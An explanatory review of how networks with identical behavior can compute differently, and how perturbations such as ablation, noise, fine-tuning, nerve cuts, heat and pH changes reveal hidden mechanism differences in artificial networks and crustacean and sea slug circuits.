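# Models That Behave Identically but Work Differently, and Whether Perturbation Can Tell Them Apart

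## What it means for models to behave alike but work differently

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two trained networks can give the same answers but compute them in different ways, and someone who looks only at the answers may be unable to tell that the networks differ.

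The difference is often harmless, but it starts to matter when a network meets conditions that its training examples did not cover. It also matters in safety audits, which check whether a hidden mechanism lies behind benign behavior, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. Neuroscientists face a version of this problem in animals. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) note that very different circuits can generate the same firing pattern, and they recorded a range of abnormal patterns when they disturbed a small circuit in the crab. Researchers now try the same approach on artificial networks by making a deliberate change, called a perturbation, and comparing the responses.

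For example, four tiny models could solve the same task in different ways. The task has two cues, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. In all the available data the cues agree, and the right answer is their shared value. Model A outputs *a*, model B outputs *b*, model C outputs the average of the two, and model D keeps two internal copies of *a* and outputs the larger. All four are always right on this data, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

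### How equal is equal

Two models are behaviorally equivalent if they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. In practice, people often check only that the models have the same average score, which is a much weaker test. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, writes the difference in scores as |q(O) − q(O′)|, where q grades each model's outputs against the correct labels, and warns that one number per model obscures finer differences in behavior. For example, two models that each answer 70% of the questions correctly can disagree on as many as 60% of them.

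In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often language models of comparable accuracy disagree on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The models gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions, and on 16% to 38% when only models with accuracy above 60% were compared. Chance variation between runs cannot explain this disagreement, because the prompts were fixed and the models chose their answers without randomness. Higher scores leave less room for disagreement, since two models at 95% can differ on at most 10% of questions.

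Even networks trained the same way show the effect. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) paired five sets of medical images with four network designs. For each pairing, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the seed, the number that fixed the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could not tell the networks' accuracies apart, except for two networks out of 1,000. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for a set of blood cell images to 50% for a set of breast ultrasounds. The accuracies were equal only in a weak sense, since those in one of the ultrasound groups varied by as much as 16 points.

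Equal outputs on every item of a test set are a stronger condition, and models A to D meet it. But their test set contains only two of the four possible inputs. Models A and B give different outputs on the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, whereas A and D agree on all four inputs and so compute the same function. Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ compute the same function if f(θ₁, x) = f(θ₂, x) for every input x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that this implies equality on any batch of data and equality on average over any distribution. Neither of these weaker conditions guarantees equality on every input.

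Checking that two models behave identically on every input is possible only when there are few inputs. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, could check every input for two small networks because their whole domain was the 30 sequences of zeros and ones up to length four. A language model has too many possible prompts to list, so a claim that two such models behave identically is a claim about a sample of prompts. Anyone making such a claim should also state what counts as an output, because two models may choose the same label with very different confidence.

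### Weights, circuits and algorithms

A network's mechanism is how it computes its output, and one can describe it at several levels. The weights are the most detailed description. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that reproduces a behavior. An algorithm is the procedure, stated without reference to particular neurons.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built a case where all the levels are known. The task is to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and checks the result, and another looks for duplicates by counting. They hard-coded four sorting programs and two counting programs as transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and generated 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks score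 at least 96% on the task. Whether they contain six algorithms or two depends on how finely one describes an algorithm, so anyone claiming that two networks share an algorithm has to specify the level of description.

Differences in weights alone can be trivial. Suppose hidden neuron j multiplies the inputs x by weights w_j, adds a constant b_j, applies an activation function σ, and passes the result on with outgoing weight v_j. The layer computes

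Σ_j v_j σ(w_j · x + b_j).

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so ten neurons give 3,628,800 different lists of weights for the same function.

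Rescaling is the other standard way to change a network's weights without changing its output. The common activation function ReLU, written σ, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α therefore leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the short derivation. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 turns an input of 5 into 30, and so does a neuron with weights 4 and 1.5. Doing this to every neuron in a layer rescales the whole layer, but the steps of the calculation stay the same. Rescaling doesn't work for S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, though with tanh one can flip the signs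 on both sides of the neuron.

Trained networks can have different weights and still share a computation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost no similarity. But in each network, three dimensions of the 64-dimensional internal activity were enough to do the task, and the activity in those dimensions evolved by nearly the same rule in all three networks.

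In other cases, the circuits themselves vary. He et al. examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed. They tested how each run completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. In each run, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, that carries the answer. A set qualified if transplanting its activity from another prompt made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three. The smallest set they found in the last run had five. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%, so these runs are alike only in the weak sense of having similar scores. A different number of heads also doesn't prove a different algorithm, because a network may spread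 the same computation over more parts.

Models that use different algorithms but give exactly the same outputs are easy to construct. Lžičař compares two models that do addition on a clock face with p hours. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule to every pair. With p = 5 there are 25 pairs. Changing one stored answer changes the output for one pair, while changing the rule changes the output for all 25.

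### Degeneracy and redundancy

In a 2001 paper on complexity in biological systems, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used *degeneracy* for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and distinguished it from redundancy, in which the elements are identical. The immunology review *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with boats. Sails and oars are degenerate, so a boat with both can still move when there is no wind. Twin engines are redundant, and bad fuel stops them both.

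Redundant copies protect against the loss of one copy, but they share every weakness. Degenerate parts respond alike only under some conditions, as *Networked buffering* stresses, so a suitable change of conditions can reveal the difference between them.

Model D is redundant because it has two copies of *a*. Models A and B are degenerate as a pair because they use different cues but perform the same function as long as the cues agree. A single network can also have degenerate pathways. For example, if a network output the larger of *a* and *b*, removing either pathway would not change its output on the available data. The loss would show only when the cues disagreed.

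Both properties occur in trained networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that reached several distinct internal structures for the same task, which it calls degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense. Schiffman kept training transformers under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, after they had learned clock addition. The number of internal dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to reduce performance to chance rose steeply as the networks accumulated parallel versions of the same computation.

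### Four kinds of perturbation

The mildest intervention, input stress, leaves the network unchanged and tests it on inputs unlike those on which its behavior matched another model's. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which color, shape and scale always agreed, then tested them on images in which these cues disagreed. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does something similar with objects and textures, and adds test images that weaken one cue while leaving the other unchanged. For the four models, the equivalent test input is *a* = 1, *b* = 0.

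A second kind of perturbation changes a model's components or their activity. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its activity with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test what information the component carries. In the toy example, one can set a single pathway for *a* to zero while keeping the inputs matched.

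| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1, one pathway for *a* set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The conflicting input separates A, B and C from one another but does not separate A from D. Ablation breaks A but not D, even though both follow the same rule, and the ablated D behaves like B, which follows a different rule. Separating all four models takes both tests. The result of ablation also depends on the replacement value. If the experimenter fixes D's ablated copy at 1 instead of 0, D outputs 1 whatever the input, despite its spare copy.

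Experimenters can also add random noise to the weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that different internal solutions to the same task can differ in their sensitivity to noise, at least in networks simple enough to solve on paper. Which model looks more robust can depend on how the noise is scaled. Model A has one weight of 1, and model C has two weights of 0.5. If every weight receives independent noise of variance s², then on the input *a* = *b* = 1 the output of C has twice the variance of A's. If the standard deviation of the noise is instead proportional to each weight, C's output has half the variance of A's.

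The remaining family is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. Suppose new examples show that *b* is correct whenever the cues disagree. Model B already gives the right answers and C is halfway there, but A has to start using a cue that it ignored. So relearning speed, which is how quickly a model acquires an ability it does not currently show, might reveal something that its outputs did not.

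### From a response to a mechanism

A model's response to perturbation identifies its mechanism only if responses vary more between mechanisms than within one. But responses can vary a lot within one mechanism. The two rescaled neurons above, for example, use the same algorithm and both turn an input of 5 into 30, yet adding 1 to the incoming weight raises the output to 45 in the first and to 37.5 in the second.

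Probabilities make the requirement exact. Suppose 80% of networks with mechanism 1 fail a test, and 30% of those with mechanism 2 also fail it. If a new network is equally likely to have either mechanism and it fails, the odds are 80 to 30 that it has mechanism 1, a probability of about 73%. If it had passed, the probability would be 22%. One failure is moderate evidence, but the resulting probability also depends on the starting one. If only one network in ten had mechanism 1, a failure would raise the probability to just 23%. Starting from even odds, failing a second, independent test with the same failure rates would raise it to 88%. Failing the first test again would raise it less, because any quirk that made the network fail once would probably make it fail again. The calculation assumes that no third mechanism exists.

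The hard part is that the failure rates have to come from networks whose mechanisms are known by other means. Sun and Toneva had such networks in their 600 transformers. Their score is near 1 if a network's internal activity resembles that of another network's variants as much as that of its own variants, and near 0 if it always resembles its own variants more closely. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. According to their analysis, the method can fail if implementations of one algorithm differ widely among themselves, or if an implementation of another algorithm happens to be close to them. Hard-coded networks may also be tidier than trained ones. The score also separated the trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, averaging 0.13 between the two families against 0.73 and 0.92 within them, but the evidence that these families work differently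 came from earlier circuit studies rather than from how the models were built.

The choice of perturbation can also determine the result. Lžičař tested whether candidate pairs of internal directions could account for the effect of an ablation in small compiled transformers. The correct pair beat every alternative when each direction could change only in strength, but it lost this advantage in three of four tasks when the two directions could also mix freely.

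Repeating a test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that respond to it identically. He and colleagues built two small networks that no number of input-output trials at a fixed delay can tell apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, with each trial multiplying the odds by roughly 1.2.

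## Hidden differences in animal circuits exposed by injury and heat

Small invertebrate nervous systems suit this research because biologists can find the same neuron in different animals and measure its connections. Neurons fire brief electrical pulses called spikes, and they excite or inhibit one another through junctions called synapses. Much of the work uses the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters and keeps producing rhythms after dissection. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a repeating sequence.

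### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from absent to very strong, and used five or six versions of each neuron, which made 20,250,000 circuits. They compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, every feature fell within the lobsters' normal range. These circuits included every combination of the neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses appeared in them at every strength, including zero, while the seventh was nearly always weak.

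The lobsters' range is fairly wide, so a lenient standard might explain the variety among the successful circuits. To check, Prinz and colleagues picked three of these circuits and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 near-matches, in which most synapse strengths still varied over their whole range. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues explain that such variety is possible because a circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its output has dimensions.

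Simulations cannot show that real animals produce the same behavior with different circuit parameters. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the pyloric rhythm in 69 crabs and measured synapses, currents and gene activity in smaller groups. One current, switched on by signaling molecules called neuromodulators, varied almost sixfold between crabs. The inhibition from one type of pacemaker neuron had a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. Yet each burst started and stopped at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab, with a standard deviation of at most 5% of a cycle. The rhythms did differ in speed, with cycles lasting from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds.

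Some of the variation canceled out. Crabs with strong inhibition from one type of pacemaker neuron tended to have weak inhibition from the other, so the total varied less than either part. But some of it was visible in the normal rhythm, where the receiving neuron began to fire later in the cycle when the slow type of inhibition was stronger (correlation 0.77). Someone who recorded only the undisturbed rhythm could have used that delay to make a reasonable guess at the synapse's strength.

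### A severed connection in the sea slug

Whether such differences ever matter to an animal is a separate question. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, answered it for one injury in the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea*. The slug swims away from a noxious stimulus by repeatedly flexing its whole body. Three types of neuron generate the swimming rhythm. Two of them, C2 and VSI, send fibers through a commissure, a nerve that connects the two sides of the brain. C2 must excite VSI for the animal to swim.

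Sakurai and colleagues cut this nerve in 11 slugs and performed sham operations on 11 others, exposing the nerve without cutting it. The observer who counted the flexions did not know which slugs had the cut. Before surgery, the two groups swam equally well on average. Two hours after surgery, the slugs with the cut made fewer flexions and differed much more from one another. One could no longer swim properly at all, while another made five flexions, compared with six by its sham-operated partner. The coefficient of variation in the number of flexions rose from 0.21 to 0.64 after the cut but changed little after the sham operation. Disconnecting the nerve in 34 brains kept alive in a dish also increased variability, raising the coefficient for the number of VSI bursts per swim from 0.16 to 0.47.

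Part of that rise occurs because the coefficient divides by the mean, so it goes up when the mean falls even if the spread stays the same. But this effect is small. In a later set of brains, disconnecting the nerve reduced the average number of bursts by about a quarter, which alone would raise the coefficient from 0.16 to only about 0.21.

The proposed explanation is that VSI can start its spikes either near its cell body or on the far side of the commissure, and C2 acts on it in both places. Cutting the commissure leaves only the near side. There, C2 briefly excites VSI and then inhibits it for longer, while also recruiting other neurons that excite it. If the inhibition is weak, the near side can produce the bursts instead and the slug keeps swimming, but if it is strong, the near side stays quiet and the rhythm ends early. The strength of this inhibition hardly matters in an uninjured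 slug, because the far side can produce the bursts.

Several measurements fit this account. With the nerve intact, the number of spikes that C2 could trigger in VSI ranged from 0 to 58 across animals, and it had no detectable relation to the number of bursts in a swim. After disconnection, brains with stronger inhibition tended to lose more bursts. Across 26 brains, the strength of this one synapse statistically accounted for 44% of the variance in impairment (R² = 0.44).

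The starting point of the VSI spikes, which an electrode can record before any injury, also partly predicted the damage. Of 69 brains, 17 started all their VSI spikes on the far side during a swim, 5 started them all on the near side, and 47 used both. The brains that used only the near side lost significantly fewer bursts than those that used only the far side, although there were just five brains in the near-side group. The same pattern held for single bursts. Among animals whose fourth burst of a swim had come entirely from the far side, 82% lost that burst after disconnection, compared with 23% of those whose fourth burst had come entirely from the near side.

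### Adding and subtracting a synapse

A correlation does not show that the synapse causes the vulnerability, since slugs with strong inhibition might share some other weakness. Sakurai and colleagues tested this with dynamic clamp. In this technique, a computer reads the voltage of one neuron, calculates the current that a synapse would produce in a second neuron, and injects that current in real time. The current is

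I = g · S(t) · (V_syn − V_post).

Here g is the maximum conductance of the artificial synapse, and S(t) is its activation, which rises when C2 fires and then decays. V_syn is the voltage toward which the synapse pulls the receiving cell, −80 millivolts in this experiment, and V_post is the receiving cell's voltage, which the experimenters fixed at its resting value. For example, the computer injects 15 nanoamperes of inhibiting current if g is 1,000 nanosiemens, the synapse is half activated, and the resting voltage is −50 millivolts. A negative g reverses the current and so takes inhibition away.

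The experimenters matched the artificial synapse to the natural inhibition in each brain, so adding it roughly doubled the inhibition. They then counted VSI bursts with the nerve intact and with it disconnected. All changes below are relative to the intact nerve without an artificial synapse.

| Artificial synapse | Nerve intact | Nerve disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | about 25% fewer bursts |
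| Inhibition added | no detectable change | about 58% fewer |
| Inhibition subtracted | about 27% more | within about 3% of baseline |

The clearest result comes from adding inhibition, which changed how the intact circuit produced bursts but not how many it produced. In half of the brains, some spikes had started on the near side, but with the artificial synapse switched on, every spike started on the far side. Sakurai and colleagues had deliberately created a hidden difference, and the injury exposed it. This is strong evidence that extra inhibition at this synapse is enough to make a slug vulnerable.

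Subtracting inhibition gave a less clear result, because it lengthened the rhythm even in the intact circuit. Unusually weak inhibition is therefore not hidden in the way that strong inhibition is. Subtraction may also have simply lengthened the rhythm in both conditions, rather than rescuing it after disconnection. Under the same subtraction, the rhythm was still roughly a fifth shorter in disconnected brains than in intact ones, not much less than the loss without any artificial synapse. This comparison is rough, because the intact figure comes from 9 brains and the disconnected one from 19.

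More than half of the variance in impairment also remains unexplained. Some of it may come from counting bursts in whole numbers, since a rhythm of five bursts can only shrink in steps of 20%. Other differences between the slugs probably contribute too. The experimenters do not know why the synapse varies. The slugs came from the wild and could differ in their genes or past experience, or each slug's synapse could change over time.

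The choice of injury also mattered. A second nerve connects the same two sides of the brain, and cutting it had no apparent effect on the rhythm in six brains. Cutting only that nerve would not have revealed the difference.

### Crabs that fail differently in the heat

A cut removes one connection, but heat speeds up every process in a circuit at once, and not all by the same factor. Biologists describe this with a number called Q10, the factor by which a rate grows when the temperature rises by 10°C:

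R(T) = R₀ · Q10^((T − T₀)/10).

Suppose two opposing currents balance at 11°C, one with a Q10 of 2 and the other with a Q10 of 3. At 31°C the first runs 4 times as fast and the second 9 times as fast, so the second has outpaced the first by a factor of 2.25. Two crabs that rely on different combinations of currents could therefore have the same rhythm when cool but lose it in different ways when hot.

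Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks. They then removed the crabs' stomach nervous systems and warmed the tissue in steps from 7 to 31°C. Up to 23°C, the groups were hard to tell apart. The rhythm sped up about fourfold in both the cold-kept and warm-kept groups, and the order and relative timing of the bursts barely changed. A few timing differences were statistically significant but small.

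Above 23°C the rhythms began to break down in different ways. In some preparations, one neuron fell silent while the others kept their rhythm. In others, two neurons fell silent and the third fired continuously. In still others, normal activity came and went in bouts. A few kept a regular rhythm up to 31°C. Crabs kept in the cold had less regular rhythms at 31°C than crabs in the other two groups.

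Permanent heat damage does not explain the crashes, because Tang and colleagues analyzed only preparations that recovered a robust rhythm after cooling to 11°C. They also heated one preparation to 31°C, cooled it until the rhythm returned, and heated it again. The second crash looked much like the first. This suggests that each animal's circuit crashes in a characteristic way, although repeated crashes from many animals would be stronger evidence.

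The difference between the cold-kept and warm-kept crabs is the most persuasive part of the study, because the experimenters knew the groups had different histories, saw almost no difference between them at moderate temperatures, and found one under stress. An unusually warm winter in 2011–2012 provided a natural version of the experiment. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* (2015) reports that crabs that had lived in water 6 to 8°C warmer than normal had ordinary rhythms when cool, but their rhythms did not crash until 36 or 37°C.

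The claim that individual crabs diverge in the heat has weaker statistical support. Tang and colleagues compared the timing of three pairs of neurons in each of the three groups of crabs. The variation between animals changed significantly with temperature in four of the nine comparisons, none of them in the crabs kept at 11°C. The team also did not measure the synapses or currents of the crabs they heated. They saw the circuits crash in different ways and inferred that the circuits themselves differed, reasoning that similar circuits should fail in similar ways.

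Simulations make that inference plausible. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, built models of the circuit's pacemaker neurons and found that models with very similar behavior at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures. A model's exact parameters at 11°C determined which of two ways it crashed. But if a small change in the parameters can switch a model from one way of crashing to the other, two crabs' circuits may crash differently and still work in nearly the same way.

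Marder (2018) summarized the crab work in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* by saying that extreme perturbations reveal the differences in parameters between animals. The heating experiments are good evidence for the weaker claim that the crabs differ internally, but they do not identify which synapse or current differs. Sakurai and colleagues could identify the synapse because they measured it and then changed it.

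### Acid, alkali and two stresses at once

Circuits may also differ more in when they crash than in how. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) bathed 15 stomatogastric ganglia in increasingly acidic or alkaline saline, from pH 5.5 to 10.4. The pyloric rhythm generally held up between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a range over which hydrogen ion concentration changes about 500-fold. Outside that range, the animals differed in how well they tolerated the change, but their rhythms usually failed in the same order. The rhythm weakened, then one or more neurons dropped out, then all activity stopped, and recovery followed the reverse order.

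If all circuits pass through the same stages as they fail, the stage that one has reached at a given pH measures only its fragility. Circuits with different mechanisms could be equally fragile, so a crash might not distinguish them. However, Haley and colleagues sorted the activity into only five categories, which could hide finer differences in how the circuits failed. Some of the variation was also visible at normal pH, where preparations with slower rhythms tended to be the ones with slower rhythms at the extremes.

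How fragile a circuit is may depend on the perturbation. The stomatogastric ganglia that weakened in alkali were also extremely susceptible to acid, as one would expect if some circuits were simply more fragile. But when the experimenters ran the same test on 15 ganglia that control the crab's heart, neither type of circuit was more robust overall. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 stomatogastric ganglia stopped firing, while only 6 of the 15 heart ganglia lost any of their rhythm. In moderately strong alkali, the stomach rhythm held up better. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019) reports that, in living crabs, the heart tolerated high temperatures better than the pyloric rhythm did.

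Those comparisons are between circuits, and Haley and colleagues did not know whether an individual animal that withstands one extreme stress is more or less likely to withstand another. To find out, experimenters would need to test the same animals under several stresses.

In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) combined heat with acid or alkali, heating each of 29 preparations at only one pH. At moderate temperatures, the relative timing of the bursts was the same in normal, acidic and alkaline saline. As the temperature rose, the rhythms broke down sooner in acid and alkali. At 23°C, all 15 controls still had a strong normal rhythm at least 95% of the time, but 2 of 8 preparations in acid and 2 of 6 in alkali did not. A mild stress can therefore leave a circuit's output almost unchanged and still reduce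 its tolerance to a second stress.

The form of the breakdown may also depend on the conditions. At 23 and 25°C, one neuron fired at extra points in the cycle in three of the eight preparations in acid, but in none outside the acid group. With groups this small, the difference is only suggestive. Hampton and colleagues also doubt that one can identify the failed component from a crash, because the pyloric circuit is highly degenerate and each component's contribution probably changes as the circuit warms up. In the models from *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), for example, removing the same current can have different effects at low and high temperatures.

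### The animal's current state

A circuit's tolerance of heat can also change while its wiring stays the same. The stomatogastric ganglion receives neuromodulators from other parts of the nervous system, which alter how its neurons and synapses behave. Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, studied the gastric mill rhythm, a slower stomach rhythm in the same ganglion. In the isolated circuit, a modest rise in temperature stopped the rhythm because more current leaked through the membranes of the neurons that generate it. Activating the neuromodulatory inputs restored the rhythm.

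The effect of heating can depend on how much of the nervous system is heated. In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, Städele and Stein (2022) found that warming only the stomatogastric ganglion made the gastric mill rhythm crash, and that also warming the upstream ganglia to the same temperature restored it. The added warmth upstream increased the activity of a neuron that supplies the circuit with neuromodulators. Testing the ganglion alone would have made the circuit look much more fragile than it is in a crab whose whole body warms up.

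Neuromodulators could also account for some of the differences between crabs. *The role of feedback and modulation in determining temperature resiliency* (2023) notes that one current they activate can extend the temperature range of both stomach rhythms by offsetting the extra leak that heat causes. Goaillard and colleagues found that this current varied almost sixfold between crabs. They measured it by applying a fixed dose of a neuromodulator, so the variation reflects how strongly each crab's neuron can respond. The current's contribution at a given moment also depends on how much neuromodulator is present. A crab that tolerates heat well might therefore have a different circuit, or the same circuit with more neuromodulator.

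Tolerance can also change within one preparation over time. When experimenters cut the neuromodulatory inputs to the pyloric circuit, its rhythm at first becomes unstable and less robust. More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, found that stability and robustness both recover after a prolonged period without the inputs. Two heat tests on the same circuit, one soon after the cut and one much later, could therefore give different results. To attribute such a difference to stable differences between animals, an experimenter would have to test each animal more than once and in a known state, or build circuits whose mechanism is known from the start, as in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022).

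## Animal experiments on circuits whose mechanisms are known

The heated crabs probably had different circuits, but nobody knew beforehand which crab had which. If experimenters choose the mechanism themselves, they can check whether a circuit's response reveals it. Morozova, Newstein and Marder did this in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*. They connected pairs of crab neurons with artificial synapses and chose how each pair would produce its rhythm.

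### Two ways for neurons to take turns

Two neurons that inhibit each other can fire in alternation, and such circuits underlie many rhythmic movements. Morozova and colleagues built one from two neurons that normally take part in the gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing. They silenced the neurons by using drugs to block their usual inputs. Then they used dynamic clamp, the technique from the sea slug experiments, to add an inhibitory synapse in each direction. They also gave each neuron an H current, which switches on when inhibition lowers the neuron's voltage and slowly pushes the voltage back up. The two neurons then began to fire in alternating bursts.

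Each neuron inhibits its partner only while its voltage is above a level called the synaptic threshold, so the neurons can switch between active and silent in two ways. In *release*, the active neuron's voltage falls below the threshold and it stops inhibiting its partner, which can then fire. In *escape*, the silent neuron's voltage rises above the threshold, so it starts inhibiting the active neuron and shuts it off.

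The threshold determines which of these happens first. A silent neuron can easily rise above a low threshold, which produces escape, and an active neuron soon drops below a high one, which produces release. Because a computer generated the synapses, the experimenters could set the threshold between −54 and −50 millivolts for escape or between −38 and −30 millivolts for release, and could switch a single pair of neurons from one mechanism to the other.

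Neurons vary, so the same threshold can produce different mechanisms in different pairs. Morozova and colleagues therefore classified each circuit by comparing the threshold, V_th, with the average voltage of its neurons, V_mean:

Q = (V_mean − V_th) / V_mean.

They counted a circuit as escape if Q was below about −0.04 and as release if Q was above about 0.1. For example, an average of −50 millivolts and a threshold of −54 give Q = −0.08, which is escape. An average of −40 and a threshold of −34 give 0.15, which is release. Circuits between these cutoffs use a mixture of the two mechanisms, and Q changes smoothly, so escape and release are two ends of a range.

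### How much the normal rhythm gives away

Morozova and colleagues compared ten escape circuits with ten release circuits while varying the strength of the synapses and of the H current. For a range of settings, they found no significant difference between the two mechanisms in the speed of the rhythm, the size of the voltage swings, the number of spikes per burst or the rate of spikes within a burst. They concluded that it is practically impossible to identify an unknown mechanism from the normal spiking alone.

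That conclusion looks too strong for these circuits, because one feature did differ. The duty cycle, the share of each cycle that a neuron spends firing, averaged 19.5% in escape and 42.4% in release, with a standard deviation of less than 4 points in each group. A cutoff at 31%, about three standard deviations from both averages, would classify nearly every circuit correctly. An experimenter can measure the duty cycle from spikes alone. A comparison of ten circuits per group could also have missed modest differences in the other features.

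The conclusion is more plausible for a natural circuit. Someone who records from one has no known escape and release circuits to compare it with, and its duty cycle could be high or low for an unrelated reason.

### Opposite responses to the same change

When the experimenters changed the strength of the artificial currents, escape circuits kept their rhythm only if the synapses and the H current were both strong or both weak. If their strengths were mismatched, one or both neurons usually stopped bursting. Release circuits kept alternating over a much wider range of combinations.

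Even when both kinds of circuit kept their rhythm, strengthening the H current sped up escape circuits and slowed release circuits. A stronger H current lifts the silent neuron over the threshold sooner in escape circuits, but keeps the active neuron firing longer in release circuits. Strengthening the synapses slowed both kinds. So the direction of the response identifies the mechanism if the experimenter changes the H current, but not if the experimenter changes the synapses.

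Heat seemed to reverse the ranking. Morozova and colleagues warmed the circuits from 10 to 20°C, at first holding the artificial synapses and H current constant so that only the neurons themselves responded to the temperature. Nine of the 15 release circuits lost their rhythm, whereas escape circuits generally kept theirs at an almost constant speed. Warming lowered the neurons' resting voltage from −59.0 to −63.7 millivolts on average and reduced the height of their spikes from 17.9 to 12.3 millivolts. In a release circuit, the threshold is so high that much of the inhibition comes from spikes rising above it, so smaller spikes weaken the inhibition and make the rhythm less reliable.

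But synapses and currents in a real crab also change with temperature. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with artificial currents whose strength doubled over the 10°C rise, and then with currents whose strength and speed of activation both doubled. Measurements in this ganglion typically show a doubling.

| What changed with heat | Release circuits | Escape circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | sped up, and 9 of 15 stopped | steady speed |
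| Neurons and strength of artificial currents | slowed, with larger voltage swings | steady speed |
| Neurons, and strength and speed of artificial currents | no significant change in speed | sped up sharply |

Under the most realistic conditions, both kinds of circuit kept their rhythm, but the difference in speed reversed. Someone who used the first test to identify release rhythms by their speeding up in the heat would have mistaken each kind of circuit for the other. The response to heat depends on the mechanism, but also on the temperature sensitivity of parts that both mechanisms share.

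The first test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because six of the 15 release circuits survived it. If the two types were equally common to begin with, the odds calculation used earlier would give a survivor a 29% chance of being a release circuit, even if every escape circuit survived. Some escape circuits crashed, usually because one neuron was much less excitable than the other and could not cross the threshold.

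Heat can also change the mechanism it is meant to reveal. One circuit was a mixture at 10°C and a pure release circuit by 20°C, but its rhythm ran at a constant speed over most of that range. Simulations of the three-part pyloric rhythm show something similar. In all 36 models in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, the contributions of the different currents changed with temperature while the relative timing of the bursts stayed about the same. A current that ended each burst at 10°C might no longer do so at 25°C.

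In the last perturbation, the experimenters gave eight pairs of neurons an artificial version of the current that neuromodulators switch on, the same current that varied widely between crabs. In escape circuits, it left the frequency almost unchanged, at 0.236 cycles per second before and 0.237 after. In release circuits, the frequency fell from 0.289 to 0.22, and the number of spikes per burst rose from 7.6 to 14.4. The current also restored the rhythm in all four overheated release circuits they tried it in. In circuits with a mixed mechanism, it made the rhythm less regular.

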